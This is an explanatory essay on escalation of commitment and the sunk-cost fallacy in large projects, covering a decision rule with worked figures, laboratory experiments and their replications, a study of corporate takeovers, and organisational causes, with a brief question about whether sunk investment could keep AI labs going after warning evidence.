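# Escalation of commitment and sunk costs in large technology projects

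## What is a sunk cost, and when is it a mistake to carry on?

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Psychologists, economists and management researchers have studied it since the 1970s, in the laboratory and in power stations, aircraft programmes, software projects and wars. One reason people give for persisting is that stopping would waste what they have already put in. Economists consider this reasoning a mistake, commonly called the "sunk-cost fallacy". But people who persist with a troubled project are often right to do so, and telling the two situations apart requires some definitions and arithmetic.

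A sunk cost is one that can no longer be recovered or avoided. The standard advice is to ignore it. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising spending proposals, excludes sunk costs because an appraisal concerns only the costs and benefits of decisions still to come. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) illustrates the point with a story adapted from the economist Richard Thaler. A man wins a free ticket to a football game and persuades a friend to buy a $12 ticket and join him. When a blizzard starts, the winner would rather stay at home, but the friend insists on going so as not to waste the $12. That money is gone whether the friend goes or not, so it is not a reason to go. Each of them should go only if seeing the game is worth travelling through the blizzard.

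Sunk costs can be effort or lives as well as money. Arkes and Blumer mention the effort someone has put into an unhappy relationship, and the argument some people made during the Vietnam War that peace without victory would waste the lives already lost.

An avoidable cost is one that stopping would save. Salvage value is what stopping would recover, through sale, reuse or refunds. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. ACCA's *Relevant costs*, a guide from an international accountancy body, gives the example of a company that keeps an asset to make a new product instead of selling it. The asset's original price and its value in the accounts are irrelevant, but the cash the company gives up by not selling is a cost of carrying on.

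Salvage value is easy to overestimate. Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, argues that most of the cost of a $1 billion steel mill is sunk, even though the owner could sell it to another steel company. The owner will want to sell when steel prices are low, which is when the mill is worth little to other steel companies too. Little of an airliner's cost is sunk, because airlines can lease planes or resell them in an active second-hand market. Office equipment, trucks and computers fall in between. Many industries can use them, but buyers cannot easily judge a used machine's quality, so they offer well below the original price even when it is almost new. How much of a cost is sunk therefore varies by asset and depends on the state of the market at the time of the decision.

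### The forward-looking rule

Suppose a company is part of the way through a project and has to choose between finishing it and stopping now. Let p be the chance that the project succeeds, V the value of the result if it does, C the avoidable cost still to come, and S the salvage value. For simplicity, a failed project is worth nothing and the company cares only about the average outcome. Finishing is then worth pV − C, and stopping is worth S. The company should continue only if

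pV − C > S.

Past spending does not affect this comparison. If the company has already spent K, the whole project's net value is pV − C − K if it finishes and S − K if it stops, so K cancels out.

A hypothetical company has spent $800m on a plant. Finishing it will cost another $250m, with a 60% chance of a result worth $400m. The site would sell for $50m today. The expected value of the result is 0.6 × $400m, or $240m, so continuing is worth −$10m. Stopping is worth $50m, so the company should stop. If the remaining cost were $100m, continuing would be worth $140m, more than the $50m from stopping, and the company should finish.

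| | $250m still to spend | $100m still to spend |
|---|---|---|
| Value of continuing from here | −$10m | $140m |
| Value of stopping now | $50m | $50m |
| Whole project, if finished | −$810m | −$660m |
| Whole project, if stopped | −$750m | −$750m |

In the second column the company is right to finish the plant, even though the project loses money. Finishing leaves it $660m down on average, compared with $750m if it abandons the plant. With hindsight it should never have started, because even if the plant succeeds the company will have spent $900m on something worth $400m.

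A cost overrun alone therefore does not show bias, because it is measured against the original budget, which is not in the rule either. If the company had budgeted $600m for the plant in the second column, it would be heading for a 50% overrun and would still be right to finish, whereas if it had budgeted $1,050m for the plant in the first column, it would be exactly on budget and should stop.

An overrun is still evidence about C, though. If managers have said for three years in a row that another $100m would finish the job, the remaining cost is probably not $100m. Someone who applied the rule each year using the managers' estimate would approve the spending every time and could lose far more than the original stake, even though they never counted a sunk cost.

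The estimate of p, the chance of success, matters just as much. With $250m still to spend, the company should finish only if p is above 75%. A manager who put it at 80% would carry on, and the calculation would look sound. Arkes and Blumer reported that people who had already put money into an imaginary project rated its chances somewhat higher than people who had not. So money already spent may affect a decision by inflating p, even if nobody cites it as a reason.

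The rule counts the $100m at face value, which is fine if the company can fund every worthwhile project. If money is short and the same $100m would bring in $220m elsewhere, stopping is worth $170m (the $50m site plus a $120m gain) and finishing is worth only $140m. The rule also covers only a single choice between finishing and stopping. It leaves out the option of spending a little to learn more, which can be a good reason to continue after bad news.

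### "We have already spent" and "we are nearly done"

Past spending, K, is not in the rule, but it usually affects C and S, which are. Completed work does not have to be paid for again, so C falls as a project goes on. Money spent on specialised equipment or foundations is hard to recover, so S is often low. Both effects favour finishing, and taking them into account is not a fallacy. In practice, people tend to argue together that "we have spent $800m", which is a bad reason to continue, and that "we need only another $100m", which may be a good one.

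In November 1981, for example, two US senators defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a costly canal project whose funding Congress was reviewing. Senator Denton objected to terminating a project on which $1.1 billion had already been spent. Senator Sasser said that ending it "at this late stage of development" would be "a serious waste of funds already invested". Sasser's phrase about wasting invested funds is a pure sunk-cost argument. His phrase about the late stage could be a reasonable point about how little work remained, but we can't tell without figures for the remaining cost and the expected benefit. Arkes and Blumer, who quote both senators, grant that they may have had other motives. They infer only that the senators expected the sunk-cost argument to be more persuasive than the alternatives.

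Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get plants under construction before opponents noticed. By the time the protests began, the builders would have put up so much that, in the executive's words, "no one in their right mind will stop us". Arkes and Blumer treat this as a plan to exploit irrational reasoning, which seems only half right, because the plan could also work on a perfectly rational regulator. Before construction of the $400m plant begins, the full $1,050m cost is avoidable and the expected value is $240m, so nobody should build it. Once $950m has been spent, only $100m of the cost remains and the rule favours finishing. Opponents therefore have a stronger case before the money is committed, while it is still what Pindyck calls a prospective sunk cost and counts in full in the decision.

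### Money owed but not yet paid

A payment that a company must make whatever it does is a sunk cost even before the money is paid. ACCA counts money "already contracted to be spent" as sunk. In its example of a committed cost, a company has a two-year lease on a machine, and the rent has no bearing on whether to use the machine for a one-month job because the company will pay it either way. *Reporting of Costs in the Financial Case* (2016), from the agency Transport Scotland, likewise tells planners to exclude costs to which they have irrevocably committed, because appraisal should deal with spending over which somebody still has discretion.

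This can reverse a decision. In the first column, the company has $250m of bills still to come and should stop. But if $150m of those bills fall under a take-or-pay contract, which requires the buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered, only $100m is avoidable and the company should finish the project.

Few contracts are that rigid, and a buyer can often pay to get out. Under IAS 37, the international accounting standard on such obligations, the unavoidable cost of a contract is the lower of the cost of fulfilling it and the penalty for failing to. The IFRS Foundation's *Costs considered in assessing whether a contract is onerous* includes this formula. If the company could cancel the $150m contract for $20m, only the $20m is sunk. The avoidable cost is then $230m, so continuing is worth $10m against $50m for stopping, and the company should stop after all. The exit charge would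 have to exceed $60m for finishing to be the better choice. An outsider therefore needs to know the cancellation terms to judge whether a firm should abandon a half-built project, and firms do not usually publish them.

Ongoing fixed costs such as head-office salaries and audit fees do not vary with output, but Pindyck points out that they end if the firm shuts down, so they are avoidable rather than sunk. Depreciation spreads the price of a factory over, say, fifteen years of accounts, which makes it look like an annual expense that closing the factory would save, but the firm spent the money at the start. Similarly, when a company cancels a project and reports a large loss, most of that loss is money it had already spent.

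### What Staw meant by escalation

The organisational psychologist Barry Staw set out the idea of escalation in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Business students played an executive who had to divide research money between divisions of a company. Some made a first investment themselves and then learned how it had turned out, while others learned that a predecessor had made it. All then decided how much more to give the same division. The students who had chosen the division themselves and seen it do badly gave it the most. Staw explained this as self-justification, meaning that they wanted to show their choice had been sound. Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed success. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support, and FORRT, a research-training network, lists one mixed result and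 one failure in its *Knee-deep in the big muddy*.

Staw broadened the account in *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action* (1981). He described a cycle in which people suffer a setback, see a chance to recoup the loss by committing more to the same course, and so risk a larger loss. He listed four things that drive them: the wish to justify earlier decisions, a social norm that favours consistency, and the perceived probability and perceived value of future outcomes. The last two are p and V in the forward-looking rule, so even in Staw's model people carry on partly because of ordinary judgements about the future.

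Escalation in this sense describes conduct, which can be right or wrong. The company that spends its last $100m on a disappointing plant is escalating, and is right to do so.

Escalation of commitment is easily confused with cost overruns and lock-in. A cost overrun is spending above budget, which can happen without any bad news about whether the project is worth finishing. Lock-in is a position that is costly to leave, perhaps because of exit penalties or because customers depend on the product. It is a feature of the situation rather than of anyone's conduct. In the rule, it means that S, the net amount recovered by stopping, is low, or negative if leaving costs more than the assets would fetch. A locked-in firm may therefore be right to stay.

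The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue more readily when more has already been spent, with future prospects held equal. It is one cause of escalation, but not the only one. In Staw's experiment, the first investment was the same size for all the students, so a difference in sunk cost cannot explain why those who had made it themselves later invested more. A manager might also escalate out of optimism or fear for their career, or because a contract makes stopping expensive.

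These distinctions matter for artificial intelligence, where the sums are very large. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, JP Morgan Chase projected in late 2025 that companies would build 122 gigawatts of data-centre capacity between 2026 and 2030, at a cost of $5–7 trillion. Some of the money in AI is already sunk, and some is tied up in long contracts. Suppose frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, find warning evidence, meaning test results or incidents suggesting that continuing could cause serious harm. They might continue because of what they have already spent, which would be a bias. They might have good forward-looking reasons to continue. Or they might correctly judge that continuing serves their own interests, because they would receive the profits and much of the harm would fall on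 other people. Governments that have staked growth or national security on the industry could be in a similar position. Would the hundreds of billions already committed to chips, data centres and products bias labs and governments against halting, and how could anyone tell that bias from the other two explanations?

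## Does money already spent change what people and firms decide?

To measure a sunk-cost effect, a researcher has to compare people who face the same future but have spent different amounts. That is hard to arrange, because people who pay more for something usually expect more from it. Someone who buys $150 running shoes will probably run more than someone who buys a $40 pair, but perhaps only because they were already keener on running. Much of the argument over the evidence is about whether a study separates the effect of past spending from the effect of these expectations.

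### The first experiments

In Staw's 1976 experiment, students made decisions for a company whose income was falling and which had $10m to spend on either its consumer products or its industrial products. Some students made this choice themselves, and others were told that a predecessor had made it. Each student saw five years of results, in which the chosen products had either become profitable or kept losing money while the other products did the opposite. The students then divided another $20m between the two. They gave the most money to the chosen products when they had made the choice themselves and those products were losing money.

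But the groups differed in more than responsibility. Students who picked consumer products presumably had some reason to think those products were the better investment, and a few bad years may not have changed their minds. Some of the students who inherited that choice would have picked industrial products. Staw attributed the extra money to self-justification, but part of it could reflect a difference of opinion about the company's prospects.

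Arkes and Blumer varied whether money had already been spent. They asked one group of students to imagine being president of an airline company that had put $10m into a plane that conventional radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival brought out a plane that was also undetectable but much faster and far more economical. The students had to say whether they would spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish their own. For another group, the company had spent nothing, and an employee suggested using its last $1m of research funds to build such a plane, with the rival's already on the market. Two further groups answered the same questions about "Acme Airlines" instead of a company of their own.

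| Whose company | Money already spent | Would spend the money |
|---|---|---|
| Yours | $10m | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Yours | None | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Acme | $10m | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Acme | None | 2 of 37 (5%) |

People were more willing to finish the plane when the company was theirs, but they were also more willing to start it from scratch. The gap between willingness to finish and willingness to start was 69 percentage points for "your" company and 58 for Acme, so personal involvement does not seem to have added much to the gap. Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion about the effect of personal involvement.

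The gap is very large, but some of it may not be a sunk-cost effect. Another $1m is more likely to produce a plane that flies if the project is already 90% complete than if it is only an employee's suggestion. Arkes and Blumer worried instead that a $1m plane might sound shoddy, so they repeated the "nothing spent" question with a $10m budget and again got 10 of 60. But that budget is ten times what it takes to finish the part-built plane, so neither comparison holds both the remaining cost and the state of the project fixed. Another group of students put the part-built plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100, against 34 for the new proposal. Arkes and Blumer treat this difference as bias. Some of it could be reasonable, but seven points looks too small to explain much of the gap in the table.

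Arkes and Blumer (1985) regarded their ski-trip question as a purer test of the sunk cost effect. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for a trip to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more, and then found that both were for the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 (54%) chose the $100 trip. To test whether the effect is stronger when people's own money is at stake, a later version told students that they had won a free trip and could take either one, with the same prices attached. Of 86 students, 44 (51%) chose the $100 trip, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. But the prize-winners had no sunk cost, so something else must explain their answers, perhaps a feeling that a $100 trip ought to be better, and it could explain most of the first group's answers too. For the same reason, little can be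 concluded from the finding that economics students who had covered sunk costs that term did no better on the ski question than other students.

Past spending can also discourage new spending. In another scenario, the owner of a printing company has just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new press when a bankrupt competitor offers a much better press for $10,000. Of the participants told they had bought trucks, 49 of 64 would take the offer, compared with 43 of 81 told they had bought a press, although the percentage improvement over their current press was the same. Several in the second group explained that they already had a good, expensive new press.

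The theatre experiment is the most convincing of the set because it used real customers and set the price at random after they had decided to buy, so keenness should not differ between the price groups. The first 60 people who asked at the box office for a season ticket to the Ohio University Theater's 1982–83 season were charged the full price of $15, $2 less or $7 less. The ticket seller described the discounts as a promotion. Arkes and Blumer left out six buyers who had come as couples and counted colour-coded ticket stubs for the other 54. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 for those with $2 off and 3.29 for those with $7 off.

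The statistics are weak, however. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays. For the first five, Arkes and Blumer used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction and so are easier to pass. Neither comparison would have reached the 5% level on the more usual two-tailed test. Oddly, a $2 discount also reduced attendance as much as a $7 one. Perhaps paying the full price mattered, or a discount of any size made the plays seem less worth seeing.

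### Attempts to repeat them

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), gave a Polish translation of Staw's scenario to 365 people, about 50% more than in the original study. Participants put more money into whichever products had done well, regardless of who had made the first choice. People who were good with numbers or inclined to reflect before answering behaved no differently from the rest. The researchers left out one step of Staw's procedure, in which students who made the first choice wrote a short justification of it, because writing might also help people remember the figures. If Staw was right that people persist to justify themselves, writing the justification may have contributed to his result.

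The preregistered replication of 2025 partly supported Staw. Earlier attempts to replicate Staw's experiment also had mixed results. Białek and colleagues list one that found escalation in simulated management decisions, one that did not find it in marketing decisions, and one that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. The economists Martens and Orzen re-examined the experiment in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (2021) and observed a sunk-cost effect.

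Scenarios like Arkes and Blumer's have a somewhat better replication record. Białek and colleagues count a recent experiment by the economists Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell as a success. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a registered replication, reproduced two of the three studies in a 1996 paper in which Arkes argued that people persist to avoid seeming wasteful. The record for sunk effort is worse. According to FORRT's *Sunk-Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments*, a researcher named Otto tried and failed three times to reproduce a 2009 finding that people stick with something because of the effort they have put in.

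Nearly all of these experiments use imaginary money, which is a harder problem. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, gave participants a similar choice but made their earnings depend on what they decided. Each project needed one investment to start and a second to finish, and participants decided whether to make the second. The experimenters varied the size of the first investment and whether the participant was responsible for it, so differences in past spending did not come from differences in enthusiasm.

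The larger the first investment, the less likely people were to continue, which is the reverse of a sunk-cost effect. An earlier version of the paper, *Still in Search of the Sunk Cost Bias* (2020), also reported that responsibility for the first investment made no difference, and that people with a stronger dislike of waste did not react more strongly to money already spent. The same participants showed the ordinary sunk-cost effect when they answered the usual kind of hypothetical questions. Even those who showed a strong bias in their hypothetical answers became less willing to continue after a larger first payment when the money was real.

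Negrini and colleagues suggest that their participants judged the project separately from the rest of their money. Someone who does this after losing a lot on a project may be reluctant to risk losing more. This seems plausible for people spending their own earnings in a laboratory. A manager's situation is in one respect closer to the hypothetical scenario, because the money at risk belongs to the company. So the experiment is good evidence that answers to hypothetical scenarios are a poor guide to what people do with their own money, but it doesn't show how executives decide when spending a company's money.

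### A test on company takeovers

In real organisations, it is usually hard to separate the effect of money already spent from the effect of expectations. For example, two studies found that American basketball teams stuck with players they had picked early in the draft, the annual selection of new players. But a team that uses an early pick on a player believes he is good, and may be slow to learn otherwise.

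Guenzel (2025), in *In Too Deep*, avoided this problem by studying takeovers whose price changed after the buyer had committed. Companies sometimes pay for an acquisition with their own shares. In a merger with a fixed exchange ratio, the contract sets the number of shares the buyer will hand over, and the deal then takes about three and a half months on average to complete. If the buyer's share price rises in that time, the shares are worth more, so the acquisition costs more in dollars than when the buyer agreed to it.

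A hypothetical buyer worth $1bn agrees to acquire a smaller company for three million of its own shares, which are worth $50 each, or $150m in total, on the day of signing. An unexpected rise in the stock market then lifts the buyer's shares by 8.5% to $54.25, so the acquisition has cost $162.75m by completion. The extra $12.75m is unrelated to the quality of the acquired business, and the executives did not choose to pay it.

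The buyer's own share price would not do for this purpose, because it might rise on the news that the deal is a good one, and a company has every reason to keep a good acquisition. Guenzel therefore used only the movement of the whole market, adjusted for how strongly companies in the buyer's industry usually move with it, and subtracted the market's normal growth. The measure of the cost shock is

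unexpected market movement × fraction of the price paid in shares × (price of the deal ÷ market value of the buyer).

In the example this is 8.5% × 1 × 0.15, or about 1.28% of the buyer's value.

This is close to random because hardly anyone can predict what the market will do over the next three months. Guenzel found that deal size, buyer size and several other characteristics did not predict the market movement. The comparisons are also between deals from the same year, so differences between boom years and bad ones do not drive the result. Buyers can still pull out of a signed deal, and if those with doubts did so whenever the price rose, the remaining buyers would be the more enthusiastic ones, which could bias the result. But withdrawals after a market rise are rare, and the result held when Guenzel removed the deals most likely to collapse.

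The sample contains 279 acquisitions by listed US companies that the buyer later sold off or otherwise gave up completely, along with similar acquisitions that buyers kept. The median deal was worth $99m. Guenzel estimated the divestiture rate, which is roughly the chance that a company still holding an acquired business gets rid of it in a given year. In the basic model, a shock of x per cent of the buyer's value multiplies that rate by e^(−0.065x). Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the shock, a difference of 1.28 percentage points, multiplies the rate by e^(−0.083), or 0.92, a fall of 8%. Versions with more controls give a fall of about 9%. These falls are relative, so if companies would otherwise have sold ten acquisitions in a year, they would sell about nine.

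A rising market might affect these decisions in ways other than through the price, perhaps by making the acquired business more valuable or the buyer more confident. Guenzel checked this with two placebo tests, both using market movements that could not have changed the price. Market movements in the months just after completion, when the buyer had already handed over the shares, did not predict whether companies kept their acquisitions. In mergers where the contract fixed the price in dollars and let the number of shares vary, market movements between signing and completion also had no detectable effect, although there were only 91 such deals, so the test could have missed a small effect. Neither test can rule out that a higher price itself changes how the buyer runs the business, for instance by changing how much it invests. The estimate barely changed when Guenzel added controls for debt,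 performance and access to finance.

In one sense these buyers did not pay more, because they gave up the same number of shares whatever the market did and their cash was unaffected. Executives still seem to have responded to the extra cost, although it was mostly a larger number attached to the deal. Their response is harder to explain rationally because the companies had no less money to spend and had learned nothing new about the business.

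Guenzel also finds that accidental changes in the price of an acquisition matter less once the chief executive who made the deal has left. The chief executive had changed between purchase and sale for 57% of the businesses that companies eventually divested. While the original executive was still in office, an interquartile rise in cost reduced the divestiture rate by 13%. After a change it reduced the rate by 7%, an estimate of borderline statistical significance. New chief executives often sell their predecessors' purchases for other reasons, but those reasons would apply equally to deals that the market had made cheaper and to those it had made more expensive.

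That suggests the cause is the executive's own psychology. Another possible explanation is that executives expect their boards to hold a loss against them. If so, younger executives, who have longer careers ahead, should be more affected, but Guenzel found no sign of that.

Guenzel estimated how long buyers delayed selling a business because market movements had raised the price they paid for it. The median delay was 38 days and the average was 87, compared with a median of more than three years from purchase to sale. During the delay, the buyers' shares underperformed their industry by an average of 3.9%, but Guenzel is cautious about this figure because poor performance might itself have prompted the sale. Past cost biased these executives, if Guenzel is right, but they also responded to evidence. Bad news had a much larger effect on their decisions than past cost did, and the divestiture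 rate rose by nearly half when the acquired business's industry was in distress.

### From takeovers to very large projects

Guenzel's results make it hard to believe that the bias is limited to students answering questionnaires. The executives were experienced, their decisions were real, and business journalists often reported on the changing price of such deals. Publicity and expert advice evidently do not remove the effect, though they may reduce it. The divestiture rate fell by 16% in the smallest quarter of buyers and by 8% in the largest, and Guenzel takes the size of a company as a rough sign of how sophisticated its chief executive is. The groups are small, so the difference between them is uncertain. I would guess that large companies are less prone to the bias than small ones, but not immune.

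Two other features of the result suggest that sunk costs may have a stronger effect on decisions in some large technology projects. The effect was about 13% for buyers with easy access to money and 6% for those short of it. A company that cannot afford to keep a failing business has to sell it, whatever its chief executive wants, whereas a rich company or a government can keep paying for much longer. The effect also depended on the original chief executive, and the person who made the founding commitment often still runs a young technology company.

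Guenzel's estimate doesn't show how large the effect would be for a much larger sunk cost. It comes from changes in the cost of a deal equal to a per cent or two of the buyer's value. If a company had sunk half its value into a project, the formula would give e^(−3.25), a 96% fall in the chance of stopping, which is too far outside the data to be believable. It is also unsafe to assume that the effect stays small. Nobody can randomly assign a $50bn project to one company and a $100bn project to another, so direct evidence at that scale will probably never exist.

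Selling an acquisition also differs from stopping a technology project. The seller receives a price, and the business carries on under another owner. Stopping a half-built power station or an aircraft development programme often recovers much less, and it ends the project for good. Escalation means putting more money into a project, and a company can keep an acquisition without doing that. Guenzel has only correlations for research spending and venture capital. Venture capital funds that already own part of a start-up tend to keep funding it, especially when it eventually fails, but they might simply have believed in it for too long.

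All of this evidence concerns bad news about returns, such as a plane that will not sell or a division that is losing money, where the people deciding or their company bear the loss. None of these studies tested whether people who have spent more take less notice of a warning that the project could hurt somebody else. The nearest work is *Wronging past rights* (2019), in which Meyers, Białek and three colleagues tested whether sunk costs make people more willing to continue a harmful action, and concluded that the bias distorts moral judgment. But deciding whether to continue an action known to be harmful is different from judging an uncertain warning. The radar-blank plane study offers only a hint about how past spending affects such judgments, in the seven-point difference in how students rated the plane's chances. If past spending can raise someone's estimate of the chance that a project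 will succeed, it could plausibly lower their estimate of the chance that it will cause harm, but that is a guess.

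## Why do organisations keep failing projects alive?

Past cost typically delayed Guenzel's buyers by only a few weeks, but some failing projects last for years, so money already spent is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Staw and fellow management researcher Jerry Ross sorted the causes into four groups: the project itself, the psychology of the people in charge, social pressure on them, and the organisation around them. Some of these causes can keep a project going even when everyone involved reasons well.

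### The project itself

*Project selection and termination*, an article for project managers, draws on Staw's work to list features of a project that can keep it going: the size of its payoff, the alternatives to it, its salvage value and the cost of closing it. All of these matter to a decision based only on future costs and benefits, so a manager who continues because of them may be right.

Interim financial results can mislead. If a plant will earn nothing until its eighth year, the lack of revenue in year five is not bad news. Managers then have to rely mainly on forecasts, which often come from the people building the plant.

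Managers can keep a failing project alive by comparing the cost of closing it with the cost of running it for one more quarter. Suppose closing a project would cost $30m in redundancy pay and cancelled contracts, while running it costs $10m a quarter. A manager who compares these two figures will choose another quarter every time. But the extra quarter only postpones the $30m. After a year the company has spent $40m and still has to pay to close. Another quarter is worthwhile only if it adds more than $10m to the project's value or takes more than $10m off the closing cost.

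People also persist when they feel nearly finished. *Too Close to Quit* (1998) found that experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and MBA students were much more willing to invest in a project that was closer to completion, but it did not find the typical sunk-cost effect. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* (Wang and Keil, 2007) combined 20 experiments and found a large sunk-cost effect, which was stronger for information technology. The two results may be compatible, because scenarios like the radar-blank plane raise the money spent and the degree of completion together. A project can also look nearly finished when it is not, since it can be 90% complete on the original plan and still have half its cost ahead.

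### Self-justification

Staw argues that stopping a project would force managers to admit they chose badly, while spending more leaves a chance that the choice will turn out well.

If this is right, responsibility should matter most after bad news, because a manager whose project is thriving has nothing to justify. Staw's students did behave this way. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* repeated the task with 400 people. On average, they gave these amounts, out of $20m, to the division that had received the first investment:

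| | Participant chose the division | Someone else chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Good results | $11.49m | $9.02m |
| Bad results | $8.41m | $6.99m |

People who were responsible for choosing a division gave it about $2.5m more than others did after good results and $1.4m more after bad ones, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Even people who had chosen a failing division gave it less than half the money. As in the original experiment, part of the effect of responsibility could be a simple preference for the division they had picked.

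Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, tested the effects of responsibility and preference separately, using real money. Participants played a simplified poker game against a computer. Each bet was twice the last, rising from 10 points to 160, and players could quit at any point and keep the points they had not bet. In half the hands of the first experiment, the computer made the early bets for them. Allowing for the odds, players were more likely to bet again if they had made the earlier bets themselves. In later experiments, a preference for the first bet also made people more likely to continue, but responsibility still had an effect. Players with neither responsibility nor a preference were more likely to give up on hands worth playing, so feeling responsible makes people less likely to quit too early but more likely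 to continue too long.

In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) compared the proposed causes using a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. Preference for the original choice had a small effect, too small to fully explain the effect of responsibility. They also found no difference in escalation between experiments where people made the first decision and experiments that asked them to imagine having made it. Sleesman and colleagues took this as evidence against the preference explanation, since people who really choose should like their choice more. Doerflinger and colleagues point out that the result is equally a problem for self-justification, because someone who only imagines having made a decision has little to justify.

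Defenders of self-justification have argued since the early 1990s that rival theories mostly add to it rather than replace it. This still seems tenable, but only if the effect is modest. In the 2025 replication, responsibility moved people's allocations by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and the key prediction about bad news failed. According to *The psychology of project termination*, self-justification is one of the three most studied causes, along with sunk cost and nearness to completion, but the evidence here supports it less strongly than its fame suggests. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a critical essay, interprets the meta-analysis as showing a variety of behaviours, some of them reasonable, rather than a single bias.

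### Loss framing

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory offers another psychological explanation. They proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Consider a manager who has spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget on trying to win a contract:

- Stop: lose $60,000 for certain.
- Continue: a 70% chance of losing $100,000 and a 30% chance of losing nothing.

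Continuing loses $70,000 on average and stopping loses $60,000, so the manager should stop. But suppose the pain of a loss grows with its square root, a simple way to represent the declining sensitivity. With losses in thousands of dollars, the pain of stopping is √60, or about 7.7, and the expected pain of continuing is 0.7 × √100, or 7.0, so the manager continues.

Now suppose the manager treats the $60,000 as gone and starts from today. Stopping keeps $40,000, which is worth √40, or about 6.3, if the manager values gains the same way as losses. Continuing offers a 30% chance of $100,000, which is worth 0.3 × √100, or 3.0, so the manager stops. The sums of money are the same in both versions. Even in the first version, though, this manager would stop if the chance of success fell below about 23%.

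In the third poker experiment, players were more likely to keep betting when the outcomes appeared as losses rather than gains. But gentler wording did not reduce escalation in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989), which gave a similar contract problem, with a 20% chance of success, to 123 people with managerial experience at an engineering firm. Some read that the spending so far reflected good judgement and that they could "save" the other $40,000. The rest read that it reflected poor judgement and that stopping meant accepting a $60,000 loss. The two versions also judged the manager differently, so this is not a clean test of loss framing. But Negrini and colleagues also found that people who had already put more of their own money into a project took fewer risks afterwards, so loss framing probably doesn't explain much by itself.

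### Other people

A manager who has privately given up on a project may continue it because of what others would think. Chief executives announce large projects to investors and staff, and reversing a public promise can weaken their authority even if the reversal is sensible. But *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* lists publicly stated limits among the pressures to abandon a project, presumably because a leader who has promised to stop at $2bn will be embarrassed to ask for more.

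The people around a leader can contribute to escalation. Sleesman's *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do* describes research in which managers reinforced failing strategies because they were afraid to disagree openly with the chief executive, while outside analysts praised the chief executive as bold and decisive. The chief executive could reasonably take this silence and praise as evidence that the strategy was sound. Sleesman also reports that entrepreneurs tend to persist when they see the business as part of themselves.

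### Jobs, budgets and allies

People come to depend on a large project. It pays their salaries and justifies a department's budget, and politicians want to keep the jobs in their area. These people lose a great deal if it closes, whereas the savings are spread thinly over taxpayers or shareholders, few of whom will campaign for closure. Senators Denton and Sasser, who defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, represented Alabama and Tennessee, which both had an obvious interest in it. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that keeping such projects alive often serves the coalition in charge, even when the nation loses. The coalition's members might talk about wasted investment because that sounds better than protecting jobs.

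Some organisational causes involve no such calculation. An organisation may recognise that it needs to change course but do so slowly because of its structure or poor communication. Its culture can also keep it from noticing the need. Sleesman describes an English hospital that continued unsafe practices for more than a decade, despite patient complaints, rising mortality and external investigations. The hospital's culture was strongly optimistic, and employees concentrated on positive feedback and dismissed evidence of mistakes. This is a single case with no comparison group, but because patients were at risk, it bears more directly on safety than any of the investment experiments.

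Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, observed that almost all research on escalation concerned individuals rather than organisations. They therefore studied the Shoreham nuclear plant, where the causes of escalation changed as the project went on.

### When stopping exposes the manager

*Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut, 1989) gives an economic explanation of how managers can rationally continue failing projects to protect their reputations. A manager usually finds out before the owners that a project is failing. If the manager stops it, the owners learn that the manager chose badly, while continuing hides the failure for a while.

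Chulkov and Barron (2021) built on this model in *Escalation of Commitment and CEO Departures*. In their version, some executives are better than others at choosing projects, but nobody, including the executives themselves, knows who the better ones are.

An executive with a failing project can look much more able by continuing it than by stopping it, while the owners pay for the extra work. Suppose 200 executives, half of them able, each choose one project. The able ones choose the right project 80% of the time and the others 50%, so the able ones have 20 failing projects and the others have 50. Each group stops half of its failures and quietly continues the rest. The owners see 35 executives stop, of whom 10 are able, so the chance they assign to an executive who stops being able falls from 50% to 29%. Of the 165 who continue, 90 are able, or 55%.

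This advantage lasts only until the results become public, so an executive who has hidden a failure has a reason to leave first. Chulkov and Barron looked for signs of this in more than 3,000 US firms between 1992 and 2018. After unplanned departures of chief executives, firms reported lower returns relative to their industry and began closing or selling more operations. These changes were not significantly linked to departures through illness or planned succession.

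The pattern fits the model, but it also fits other explanations. A board may force out a chief executive because it already suspects trouble, and a successor may want to declare losses early and blame the predecessor. Guenzel found no sign that career worries drove the bias in takeovers, but those executives could hide little because the share price was public.

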